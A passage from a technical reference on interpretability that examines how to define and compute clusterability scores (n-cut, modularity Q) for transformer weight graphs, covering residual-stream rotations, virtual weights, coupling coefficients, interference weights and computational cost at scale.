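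As with the circuits on CIFAR-10, part of the difference comes from how edges are counted. The method removes nodes and counts every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge. An ordinary model has hardly any zero weights, so its circuits have more edges even with the same number of nodes. Still, the small circuits are more than a product of the counting, since removing one severely impaired the model on its task, and Gao and colleagues could explain some of them in full.

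The circuit for closing strings needs only nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also described a circuit that counts nested brackets, and correctly predicted from its structure that a very long list would cause the model to make errors. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

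A circuit is the part of the network that one task needs. Even a small circuit may not be a cluster, because it can share neurons with other circuits or have many connections to them. The four components of the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9, so 78% of their edges serve something else (calculated for this reference). For the pruned digit classifiers, about 74% of a typical cluster's connection strength leads out of it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on the number of edges and the second on their strength, but there is no obvious reason a clustering algorithm would group these four components together. For bracket counting, the six main components have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

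Gao and colleagues judged their models by circuit size and did not report n-cut or Q. They released the weights, so other researchers can compute both scores, but they would need a suitable baseline for comparison. If each neuron had eight connections, the formula from Guimerà and colleagues would give a Q of about 0.40 even for connections placed at random (calculated for this report). Ordinary shuffled copies of the network could also mislead, because they would leave some neurons with fewer connections than training allowed and could break into fragments. Swapping connections within each weight matrix would avoid leaving neurons with too few connections and make fragmentation less of a problem.

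Size is the main obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect sparse models to reach the capabilities of the best ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports the same limit.

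Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its performance and made its circuits smaller. Each neuron then has fewer connections, but the model has more ways to arrange them.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an existing dense model. Changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to choose the other type. If this works at larger scales, researchers might be able to study a large model without making it sparse or modular.

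### Building the separation in

A designer can also separate parts of a network before training. Mixture-of-experts models have several subnetworks and send each input to only some of them. Golechha and colleagues describe gradient routing as a way to train specialized experts. In this method, the designer decides in advance which task each part will learn, so a user can later remove an ability by removing the corresponding part. This gives the parts separate functions directly, but only functions the designer thought of.

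A modular architecture can lower a network's absolute n-cut while contributing almost nothing to its score relative to shuffled copies. Inception-V3, an image classifier whose layers contain parallel branches, had the lowest n-cut of the ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested, at 2.91, which they attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, only about 1% higher, because shuffling weights within layers leaves the branches in place.

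Some other recent methods make a model's activity sparse rather than its weights. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that fine-tunes a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. This can make the model easier to follow without making its weight graph more clusterable.

### When the score becomes the target

When training doesn't target the clustering score, a high score may reflect how the network solves its task. When training rewards the score, it can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the clusters have separate functions. Filan and colleagues prevented one such case by rescaling the weights after every training step, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing what the network computed.

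A network can also have a low penalty without being modular, because of what the penalty leaves out. If it covers only the feed-forward matrices of a transformer, attention layers can still carry information between clusters. If it covers each matrix separately, the clusters in one layer may not match those in the next. Two clusters can also compute nearly the same thing without any connections between them, as the interchangeable clusters in GPT-2 may do.

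Barez and colleagues describe a similar failure with SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each is more likely to represent a single concept. More neurons became easy to interpret, but the network kept other features in the weak activity of the losing neurons, and a later normalization step amplified them again.

BIMT has the same weakness in principle, although it rewards short connections instead of clusters. The best protection is to test a property that training did not reward and compare the result with an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues made that comparison and found that their clusters, with a C close to 1, were no more specialized than before. For a language model, a convincing test would compare a clustered model with an ordinary model of equal loss. It would show that removing a cluster harms one ability and spares others more clearly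 than removing an equally large group of neurons from the ordinary model does.

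## What counts as a node and an edge in a transformer

The edges of an MLP's weight graph are its trained weights, but a transformer's edges have to be calculated because its layers connect only through the residual stream. Each feed-forward neuron has a read vector, which determines what it takes from the stream, and a write vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activity. In GPT-2 small, each vector contains 768 numbers, one for each coordinate of the stream. The nodes could be the stream's coordinates, the neurons or whole attention heads, and each choice needs its own rule for the edges.

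Connections also skip layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so every component can influence every later one. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small therefore form 66 connected pairs, compared with 11 in an MLP with 12 layers of neurons.

The extra connections remove one of the distortions in deep MLPs, where groups of consecutive layers form clusters with a low n-cut. If 12 layers form a chain with equally strong connections, cutting the chain in the middle gives an n-cut of 0.18. If every layer connects equally strongly to every other, the same cut gives 1.09, slightly worse than the value of 1 for a network without structure (calculated for this reference). Depth alone therefore shouldn't make a transformer look modular, unless nearby layers are much more strongly connected than distant ones.

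### The stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary

The simplest graph treats the residual stream's coordinates as nodes, as if they were another layer of neurons, and the entries of each weight matrix as edges. Golechha and colleagues in effect used this graph when they computed the within-cluster fraction C for the feed-forward matrices of Pythia-70m. This choice of nodes is a problem because the same model can be written in many different sets of coordinates.

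Suppose a stream has two coordinates, and one neuron reads only the first while another reads only the second, each with a weight of 1. If each neuron is clustered with the coordinate it reads, C is 1. The stream can be rotated by 45 degrees without changing the network's function, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match. Stream values of 3 and 1, for example, become 1.41 and 2.83. Each neuron now reads both coordinates, with weights of 0.71 and either 0.71 or −0.71, and the two neurons still receive 3 and 1. But C falls to 0.5, the value for an arbitrary division, and the n-cut rises from 0 to 1, which also means no structure (calculated for this reference).

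A rotation can also create apparent structure. Suppose a random matrix connects a wide stream to four times as many neurons, and the neurons are divided arbitrarily into two halves. C is 0.5 in arbitrary coordinates. Choosing the rotation that best suits the two halves raises C to about 0.7 (calculated for this reference), although the neurons still compute the same functions.

These rotations are exact only under certain conditions, which depend on how the model normalizes the stream before each layer reads it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, set them out for the two common methods:

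- **Root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm)** divides the stream's vector by its overall size. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't interfere with this step. Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which does depend on the coordinates. Multiplying the scales into the matrices that read the result, known as folding, solves this.
- **Layer normalization (LayerNorm)** also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which treats one direction of the stream differently from the rest. Folding this subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

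Ashkboos and colleagues prove that, after folding, any rotation of the residual stream leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix. Such a rotation has 294,528 free angles in GPT-2 small and 8.4 million in Pythia-6.9B (calculated for this reference). Each setting of the angles gives different matrices but the same behaviour.

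Rescaling ReLU neurons is a simpler symmetry of the same kind, with one free number per neuron. Filan and colleagues could remove it by fixing the overall size of each neuron's incoming weights and bias, but rotations have no equally obvious standard setting. One option is to align the coordinates with the principal components of the stream's activity, as Ashkboos and colleagues do to delete the least important directions. But this requires running the model, and the result depends on the text it is run on.

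### Why trained coordinates are not quite arbitrary

In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, the values in the stream should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

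The model doesn't need these special coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated the weights of a trained model with RMSNorm, and its loss changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and each layer. These models performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream.

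The probable cause is Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its updates depend on the coordinate system. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam after ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus tested this on a model with 12 million parameters in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell curve's value. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose updates don't depend on the coordinate system, kurtosis stayed near the bell curve's value, although training to the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. This is convincing evidence for a small model. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that, at 130 million parameters, the learning rate and other optimizer settings also affect how fast kurtosis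 grows.

Models rely heavily on the favoured coordinates once they exist. When Wang deleted the two most active coordinates from GPT-2 small, its loss on ordinary text rose by 4.2 nats, compared with 0.1 for two random directions. In Pythia-6.9B, the increases were 8.4 and 0.0. A graph of stream coordinates therefore contains some information about the model. But a few dozen unusual coordinates don't make the other thousand meaningful, and a score that depends on the unusual ones partly measures the choice of optimizer. Two models with the same behaviour could score differently because only one was trained with Adam.

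### Edges between neurons

Neurons make better nodes than residual stream coordinates because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Replacing the neurons in a layer with arbitrary mixtures of one another would therefore change what the network computes.

The edge between two neurons in different layers is the dot product of the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. For whole layers, it is the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. Rotating the stream rotates both vectors in the same way, so the virtual weight doesn't change. In the two-coordinate example, a neuron that writes only to the first coordinate has virtual weights of 1 and 0 to the two reading neurons, both before and after the rotation.

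A virtual weight describes only the direct route between two neurons. It omits routes through the components between them, including any components that delete the signal. Elhage and colleagues see hints that some neurons and heads delete information, since some neurons have write vectors that point almost opposite to their read vectors.

Virtual weights also omit part of the normalization. Wang folds the fixed parts of LayerNorm into the matrices, but not its division by the size of the stream's vector, which varies from token to token. At any one token, this division scales all the edges into a neuron equally, so it doesn't change which of them is strongest. But it makes the strength of a path through several layers uncertain.

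Many newer models, including Llama-2, have gated feed-forward neurons. Each of these neurons multiplies two signals and has a separate read vector for each signal. A graph then needs two kinds of edges into every neuron, or a rule for combining them. None of the seven models that Wang mapped has gated neurons.

### Edges between attention heads

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices compute a query and a key for each token, and the head attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The value matrix determines what the head copies from those tokens, and the output matrix determines how the head writes the result into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each matrix maps into or out of a 64-dimensional space specific to that head.

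The coordinates of an attention head's value space are arbitrary, because rotating the value vectors and adjusting the output matrix to compensate leaves the head's output unchanged. Treating the whole head as one node avoids this problem, but if the head performs several unrelated functions, the graph can't separate them.

Two products of the matrices describe the head without referring to its internal coordinates. The query-key matrix, W_QK, gives the score for how strongly one token attends to another. The output-value matrix, W_OV, maps what the head reads to what it writes. With these, Elhage and colleagues define three composition scores for an earlier head 1 and a later head 2:

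| Score | Matrix product | What head 1 can influence |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | W_QK of head 2 × W_OV of head 1 | which tokens match head 2's queries |
| Q-composition | transposed W_QK of head 2 × W_OV of head 1 | what head 2 looks for |
| V-composition | W_OV of head 2 × W_OV of head 1 | what head 2 copies |

Each score is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the two matrices' product, divided by the product of their individual norms. Elhage and colleagues then subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

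Head 1 can also influence the queries and the keys at once, which none of the three scores covers. Wang shows that this combined effect doesn't need a separate edge, because its normalized strength can't exceed the smaller of the K-composition and Q-composition scores.

### Can a fixed graph represent attention?

Researchers who looked for modules in Meta's OPT language models in 2022 decided that graph modularity was unsuitable for transformers, mainly because of attention. An attention layer processes all the tokens of a text together, so a graph with separate nodes for every token grows with the text, and there is no principled way to choose its size. A one-token text would keep the graph small, but the token could then attend only to itself.

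Virtual weights and composition scores largely answer the objection about size. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's attention pattern determines which tokens information moves between, while W_OV separately determines what information moves. W_OV is the same for every token, so one node per head is enough for a text of any length. Filan and colleagues handled a similar question in convolutional networks by using one node per channel instead of one per pixel.

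But the graph still omits the attention pattern. A high V-composition score means that head 2 can copy what head 1 wrote, if it attends to the token where head 1 wrote it. Whether it does depends on the text. Wang therefore describes the edges as potential connections.

The effects of edges also interact. The softmax function turns a head's attention scores into shares that add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the shares of all the others. An edge that increases attention to one token can therefore weaken the effect of another edge. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for such interactions. When two small changes reach the same component, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by an amount that depends on both changes and on everything the model computes afterwards. An edge's effect can depend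 on other edges, so a single number can't always express its importance.

Tan and colleagues still use a graph with heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, but they describe its edges with data from running the model on pairs of prompts. This lets them study which edges matter for a particular task. However, the graph is no longer a weight graph, and it changes with the prompts.

### The coupling coefficient

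Edges between neurons and edges between heads need a common scale before they can go into one graph. Wang extends the composition scores to every kind of component that reads from or writes to the stream. If R is the matrix with which one component reads and W the matrix with which another writes, their coupling coefficient is

κ = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. (Wang calls it C, but here C already stands for the within-cluster fraction.) For two neurons, κ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the write vector and the read vector. It is 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular.

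Heads read and write in many directions at once, some more strongly than others. Let pᵢ be the share of the reader's squared weight in its ith direction, and qⱼ the share of the writer's in its jth direction. Then

κ² = Σ pᵢ qⱼ cos²θᵢⱼ,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two directions. The shares on each side add up to 1, so κ² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

This formula gives the value expected by chance in three steps:

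1. Take a single write direction and d perpendicular axes in a stream of width d. The squared cosines between the direction and the axes always add up to 1.
2. If the direction is random, no axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/d.
3. A weighted average of quantities that each average 1/d also averages 1/d.

The mean of κ² is therefore 1/d for every kind of pair. The square root of this mean, the typical value of κ by chance, is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B.

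κ values for neurons and heads aren't fully comparable, even though they share a chance level. Two neurons can reach a κ of 1, but two heads that each use the same 64 directions equally have a κ of only 0.125 (calculated for this reference), despite being perfectly matched. If a graph uses κ directly as its edge strength, the edges between neurons can be several times stronger than any edge between such heads.

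Rotating the stream doesn't change κ, and neither does multiplying a component's read or write matrix by a constant. κ is therefore unaffected by the rescaling of ReLU neurons, but it also doesn't reflect real differences in strength. If two neurons read and write in the same directions but one has write weights 100 times smaller, both get the same edges. The normalization by Filan and colleagues preserves this difference because it fixes only the scale of the incoming weights, so a neuron with a weak overall effect keeps small outgoing weights. κ also drops the sign, as the absolute values in an ordinary weight graph do.

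| Graph | Nodes | Unchanged by rotating the stream? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrices | stream coordinates and neurons | no | connections across layers |
| Virtual weights | neurons | yes | heads, indirect routes |
| Composition scores | heads | yes | neurons, attention patterns, strength, sign |
| Coupling coefficients | heads, neurons, embeddings and output matrix | yes | attention patterns, strength, sign |

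### Random rotations instead of shuffling

Shuffled copies, the usual reference for small networks, don't suit virtual weights. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so the table of virtual weights between two layers is 3,072 by 3,072. These connections all pass through the residual stream's 768 coordinates, which limits the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) to 768. Shuffling the entries would almost certainly raise the rank above 768, giving a table that no residual stream of that width could produce.

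Shuffling the entries of the original matrices would avoid impossible tables, but it would change each neuron's overall strength and scatter the favoured coordinates. The result would also depend on how the residual stream happened to be rotated.

Wang instead asks how strongly two components would be coupled if one of them were turned at random relative to the other. A random rotation preserves how each component divides its weight among its directions, and changes only how well the directions of the two components line up. No sampling is necessary, since the variance of κ² has an exact formula:

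2(Σpᵢ² − 1/d)(Σqⱼ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)).

In an untrained GPT-2, about 2% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance and 2% were more than two below, close to what the reference predicts.

The formula also shows why the number of standard deviations above chance is a poor measure of strength for these graphs. For two neurons in a stream of width 768, the standard deviation of κ² is 1.4 times its mean. For two heads that use 64 directions equally, it is 2% of the mean. A κ² 10% above chance is therefore about 5 standard deviations above it for the heads and 0.07 for the neurons (calculated for this reference).

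Using random rotations as the reference also assumes that components could use any part of the stream equally. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. If many components use the same directions, most pairs will be coupled more strongly than chance even if no pair has a special connection. A stricter reference would preserve how heavily components use each direction and randomize only which components are aligned with each other, much as swapping edges in an ordinary graph preserves each node's number of connections.

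Testing single edges doesn't show whether a transformer's n-cut or Q, which score the whole graph, is unusual. To test that, a researcher would have to give each component its own random rotation, recalculate all the edges, and cluster the graph again. The rotations have to differ because applying the same one to every component would leave the graph unchanged.

### Large edges that do nothing useful

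Even with good nodes, a large virtual weight may have no purpose. The 623 million virtual weights between GPT-2 small's neurons are computed from only 57 million numbers in the neurons' read and write vectors, about 11 virtual weights per number (calculated for this reference). Training can't set the virtual weights independently, so creating a useful connection often creates others as by-products.

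Superposition, in which a stream carries more features than it has dimensions, makes unwanted connections unavoidable. If a two-dimensional stream has to carry three separate signals, the best arrangement spaces their directions 120 degrees apart. Each signal then reaches its own reader with a virtual weight of 1 and each of the other two readers with a weight of −0.5. This interference does little harm if the signals rarely occur together, but the weights remain. Unwanted connections make up half of the total edge strength in this graph, although the three pathways are meant to be separate (calculated for this reference).

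*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for such by-products, known as interference weights, in a trained model. It defines interference weights as connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The model had one layer, a stream of width 256 and 2.9 million parameters. The nodes were tokens, positions, possible outputs and 4,096 features that a second network had learned from the MLP layer's inputs and outputs. There were about 331 million virtual weights between these nodes.

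In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". On the direct route from input to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of this connection are ordinary tokens, so the connection can't be an error in feature extraction.

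Some large virtual weights are informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones favoured Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, as expected. But useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Each weight's estimated effect on the model's predictions was a better guide to its usefulness than its size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every level of sparsity.

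Turner and colleagues estimated these effects on about 537 million tokens of text, so their method depends on data, unlike the weight graph. They also don't expect it to scale well to the largest models. The resulting graph isn't simple either, since roughly half of a random sample of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, though only slightly.

Interference could hide modules in a larger model. Suppose each neuron in GPT-2 small has ten useful connections within its own module, each with a κ of 0.5, and only chance connections to other neurons. Each neuron can connect to 33,792 neurons in other layers, and the average κ from chance is 0.029. The useful connections then contribute 5 units of edge strength, and the chance connections contribute about 970. In Pythia-6.9B, the useful connections would still contribute 5 units, but the chance connections would contribute about 6,300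 (calculated for this reference). Even if the modules were real, an n-cut computed on all the edges would be close to the value for no structure in both models, and closer in the larger one.

Discarding weak edges is therefore almost essential. If all the directions in GPT-2 small were random, only about 14 of the 623 million neuron pairs would have a κ of 0.2 or more, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove nearly all the accidental edges. It would not remove interference weights that training has made large.

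Wang needed a stricter rule for heads because 47% of the possible edges between GPT-2 small's heads were at least two standard deviations above the random-rotation average. Wang therefore compared each edge with others of the same type that span the same number of layers and kept only the exceptional ones, which left 1,051 of 28,512 edges. Because this rule compares trained edges with each other, it can't show whether the model as a whole is more strongly connected than chance. It also makes the graph sparse, which raises the modularity Q that a clustering algorithm can find by chance.

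## The cost of computing the scores on large models

Computing a clustering score requires building the graph, clustering it, and repeating both steps for the random networks used as a reference. None of these steps is demanding for the MLPs of Filan and colleagues. The full adjacency matrix of 1,818 neurons takes up 13 MB, so a laptop can cluster it and its 50 shuffled copies. In a transformer, the residual stream connects each neuron to every neuron in the other layers, so the number of edges grows with the square of the number of neurons.

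The table compares three model sizes, the largest of which has 96 layers of 49,152 neurons, like GPT-3. The pair counts for the other two come from Wang. All other figures below are calculations for this reference unless a source is named. These calculations assume four bytes per number and count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-6.9B | 96-layer model |
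|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 36,864 | 524,288 | 4.7 million |
| Width of the stream | 768 | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Neuron pairs in different layers | 6.2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Memory for all edges | 2.5 GB | 530 GB | 44 TB |
| Memory for read and write vectors | 0.2 GB | 17 GB | 460 GB |

The edges of the largest model take up 95 times as much memory as the vectors that determine them, so it makes sense to store the vectors and recalculate edges when needed.

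### Scoring every pair

Wang scores all the pairs exactly by choosing the order of the calculations carefully. Attention heads benefit most. In Pythia-6.9B, a head's query-key and output-value matrices each have 4,096 rows and columns, and storing them for all 1,024 heads would take 137 GB. But each is a product of two thin matrices that pass through the head's own 128-dimensional space. For K-composition, the product to be measured is

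W_Q W_Kᵀ W_O W_Vᵀ,

where the first two factors belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. Wang multiplies the middle pair first, which gives a small matrix X = W_KᵀW_O with 128 rows and columns. The squared size of the whole product is then

tr(Xᵀ (W_QᵀW_Q) X (W_VᵀW_V)),

where tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two matrices in brackets are also 128 by 128, and Wang computes them only once per head. This cuts the work per pair by a factor of 1,024 and the total for head pairs from about 10¹⁷ operations to 2 × 10¹⁴. Memory use falls to a few gigabytes.

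Scoring pairs of neurons needs no such rearrangement, since each score is a single dot product, but there are far more pairs to score. Wang takes two layers at a time and multiplies all the write vectors of one by all the read vectors of the other. In GPT-2 small, this produces 66 blocks of scores, each 38 MB. Wang records the distribution of scores and the strongest pairs in each block, then discards the rest.

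On one consumer graphics card, the full calculation took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small, 4 minutes for Pythia-2.8B and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B. If the time grows in proportion to the number of operations, the 96-layer model would take about two days.

These times cover scoring but not clustering. The complete neuron graph never exists in memory, and Wang ran community detection only on the attention heads. Testing what the clusters do can also require more memory than finding them. Wang mapped Pythia-6.9B by loading its weights in parts, but could not run the head ablations because assembling the whole model required about 55 GB and the machine had 45 GB.

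### Clustering without storing the graph

Spectral clustering needs the first k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian. Common solvers, including those in the ARPACK library that Filan and colleagues used, can find them by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the adjacency matrix A and rescaling by the nodes' degrees. A doesn't have to be stored explicitly, as long as there is a way to multiply it by a vector.

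With squared virtual weights as edges, there is a shortcut. Let r be a neuron's read vector, w an earlier neuron's write vector, and x_w the entry for the earlier neuron in the vector to be multiplied. The edge is (r·w)², which equals rᵀ(wwᵀ)r. Adding up all the edges from earlier neurons gives

Σ x_w (r·w)² = rᵀMr, where M = Σ x_w wwᵀ.

M is a matrix with d rows and columns, however many neurons contribute to it. The multiplication therefore goes as follows:

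1. Start with M = 0 and go through the layers from first to last. At each layer, calculate rᵀMr for every neuron, then add the layer's write vectors to M.
2. Go back from last to first with the read and write vectors swapped, which covers each neuron's edges to later layers.
3. Add the two results for each neuron.

For N neurons, calculating rᵀMr and updating M each take about N·d² operations per pass, so the whole multiplication takes about 4N·d² operations. Dividing every vector by its length first gives squared coupling coefficients instead. The same method works for attention heads, because a head's squared coupling also depends on the earlier components only through a d-by-d matrix.

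The shortcut doesn't work with absolute values. Which of the products r·w are negative depends on r, so we can't move r outside the sum and have to calculate every edge separately.

| Operations to multiply A by one vector | GPT-2 small | Pythia-6.9B | 96-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| N·d² | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 8.8 × 10¹² | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Squared weights, full shortcut (4N·d²) | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
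| Absolute values, edges recalculated | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Either kind, edges already stored | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |

If the graph fits in memory, as it does for GPT-2 small, storing the graph takes the least computation. For the 96-layer model, the shortcut needs 48 times fewer operations than recalculating the edges.

That advantage shrinks when a solver works on several vectors at once. The solver can apply each recalculated edge to all the vectors before discarding it, whereas the shortcut requires a separate M for each vector. With 12 vectors, absolute values take about 1.3 times as many operations as squares in Pythia-6.9B and 4 times as many in the 96-layer model. A hundred such rounds on the 96-layer model would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a day and a half at 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible speed for one data-centre processor.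 The number of rounds is a guess, and solvers converge slowly when eigenvalues are close together, as they are in a graph with little structure.

Alman, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs*, studied which graphs of this general kind allow fast multiplication. They proved that when edge weights are absolute values of dot products, no algorithm can multiply to high precision in much less than N² steps unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, is false. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a faster method for the weights of a particular trained model.

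### What squaring does to the score

Squaring the weights makes strong edges count for more, so the scores aren't comparable with ordinary n-cuts. In the six-neuron network with weights of 0.9 within columns and 0.1 between them, squaring lowers the n-cut from 0.2 to 0.024.

In transformers, this emphasis helps by suppressing some of the accidental connections without a threshold. In the earlier example of neurons with ten useful connections each among many accidental ones, squaring raises the useful connections' share of the total edge strength from 0.5% to 5% in GPT-2 small and from 0.08% to 2% in Pythia-6.9B. Most of the edge strength still comes from accidental connections.

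### The cost of more clusters

Keeping clusters at about 150 neurons would require 3,500 clusters in Pythia-6.9B and 31,000 in the 96-layer model. The eigenvectors alone would then take up 7 GB and 590 GB, making them as much of a problem as the graph. Each round of k-means compares all N neurons with all k cluster centres in k dimensions, which takes N·k² operations, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ in the 96-layer model.

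Modularity Q avoids this problem. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) proves that any network can be divided into at most k clusters with a Q of at least 1 − 1/k of the maximum. The proof takes the best division and assigns each of its clusters at random to one of k groups. On average, the merged division keeps exactly 1 − 1/k of the original Q, so at least one way of merging must keep that much or more. Twelve clusters are therefore enough to reach about 92% of the maximum in a network of any size. This also makes Q a poor guide to the number of modules, since thousands of small modules can score only slightly higher than the same modules merged into twelve groups.

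### Keeping fewer edges

Keeping only a random sample of the edges also saves memory. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a version for weighted graphs that includes each edge with a probability proportional to its strength, then gives all sampled edges the same strength. If the sample has enough edges per node, its maximum Q is close to that of the full graph, and a good division of the sample can be turned into a good division of the full graph. The number of edges needed per node depends on the desired accuracy but not on the size of the graph.

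Sampling an average of 10,000 edges per neuron would reduce the 96-layer graph from 44 TB to about 190 GB. Smaller samples take less space but tend to overestimate Q, because sparse graphs contain more chance clusters. For random graphs with an average of c edges per node, McDiarmid and Skerman give a proven minimum of 0.668/√c for the highest Q and cite a prediction from physics of about 0.97/√c. By that prediction, chance alone gives a Q of about 0.01 with 10,000 edges per node and 0.10 with 100. The proven minimum means the approximation from Guimerà and colleagues is too low above roughly 180 edges per node.

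A spectral sparsifier is a more careful sample of the edges that keeps fᵀLf within a factor of 1 ± ε for every vector f. Every cut and every cluster's volume is then accurate to the same factor, so the n-cut of every division is nearly right. Alman and colleagues show how to build a sparsifier for absolute dot products in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. But small networks' scores often differed from those of their shuffled copies by only 3 to 10%, so ε would have to be around 1%. At that ε, a standard estimate of the sample size, N log N/ε² edges, exceeds GPT-2 small's total number of edges and is about a fifteenth of the 96-layer model's.

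Thresholding, which keeps only the strongest edges, changes the graph much more than random sampling does. McDiarmid and Skerman report that deleting 1% of a graph's edges changes its maximum Q by less than 0.02. But in GPT-2 small, according to Wang, keeping only coupling coefficients of at least 0.2 leaves 140,927 of the 623 million neuron pairs. Each neuron then has fewer than eight links on average, and even a random graph with so few links would have a Q of at least 0.24.

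A fixed threshold also makes the comparison with random rotations misleading. Only about 14 pairs would pass the threshold in a randomly rotated copy, and those edges would form tiny fragments with a nearly perfect score. Keeping the same number of edges in every copy avoids this problem and would lower the rotated copy's threshold to about 0.13.

Statistical selection rules can produce different densities in different models. Wang's rule for heads keeps 115,793 edges in Pythia-6.9B, about 226 per head, but about 15 per head in GPT-2 small. Chance therefore raises Q more in the smaller model.

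### Using fewer nodes

Using only attention heads as nodes makes clustering easy. The 96-layer model would have 9,216 of them, and a full table of their connections would take 340 MB. But the score then leaves out the feed-forward neurons, which hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-3's layers. Using whole layers as nodes makes the graph even smaller, but the clusters can then only be groups of layers, not modules that run side by side through the network.

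Suppose neurons are combined into larger nodes, and the combined graph adds up their edges and keeps the edges inside each group. Every division of the larger nodes is then also a division of the neurons, with the same score. For the same number of clusters, the lowest n-cut of the combined graph therefore can't be lower than that of the full graph. Its highest Q can't be higher either, so combining neurons may hide modules but can't create them. This guarantee doesn't apply to a graph of heads connected by coupling coefficients, because its edges aren't sums over a finer graph.

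Sampling neurons is riskier. McDiarmid and Skerman report that a random sample of nodes gives a reliable estimate of Q for dense graphs but not for sparse ones, so the estimate is unreliable once thresholding has made the graph sparse. Even in a dense graph, sampling can miss small modules. If GPT-2 small had modules of 150 neurons, a sample of one neuron in a hundred would contain only one or two from each, too few to show that they belong together.

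Some methods use a sample to speed up the search but still assign every node to a cluster. *Neural Normalized Cut* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two older approaches. The Nyström method builds a small matrix from a few randomly chosen nodes, and landmark methods compare every node with a few representative ones. The paper's own method trains a neural network to predict each node's cluster from its features, using small batches and only the edges within each batch. A neuron's read and write vectors could serve as its features, although the paper does not apply the method to network weights.

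These shortcuts can miss good clusters, but the clusters they find can still be scored exactly. Once every neuron is assigned to a cluster, k multiplications by the full adjacency matrix, one for each cluster, give the exact n-cut. A poor search can then only make the network look less clusterable than it is, whereas sampling or thresholding the edges can shift the score in either direction.

Louvain doesn't need to store k eigenvectors, but on the full 96-layer graph it would still have to go through 44 TB of edges in its first round. Because it maximizes Q, it is also subject to the resolution limit.

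### Avoiding the cost of shuffled copies

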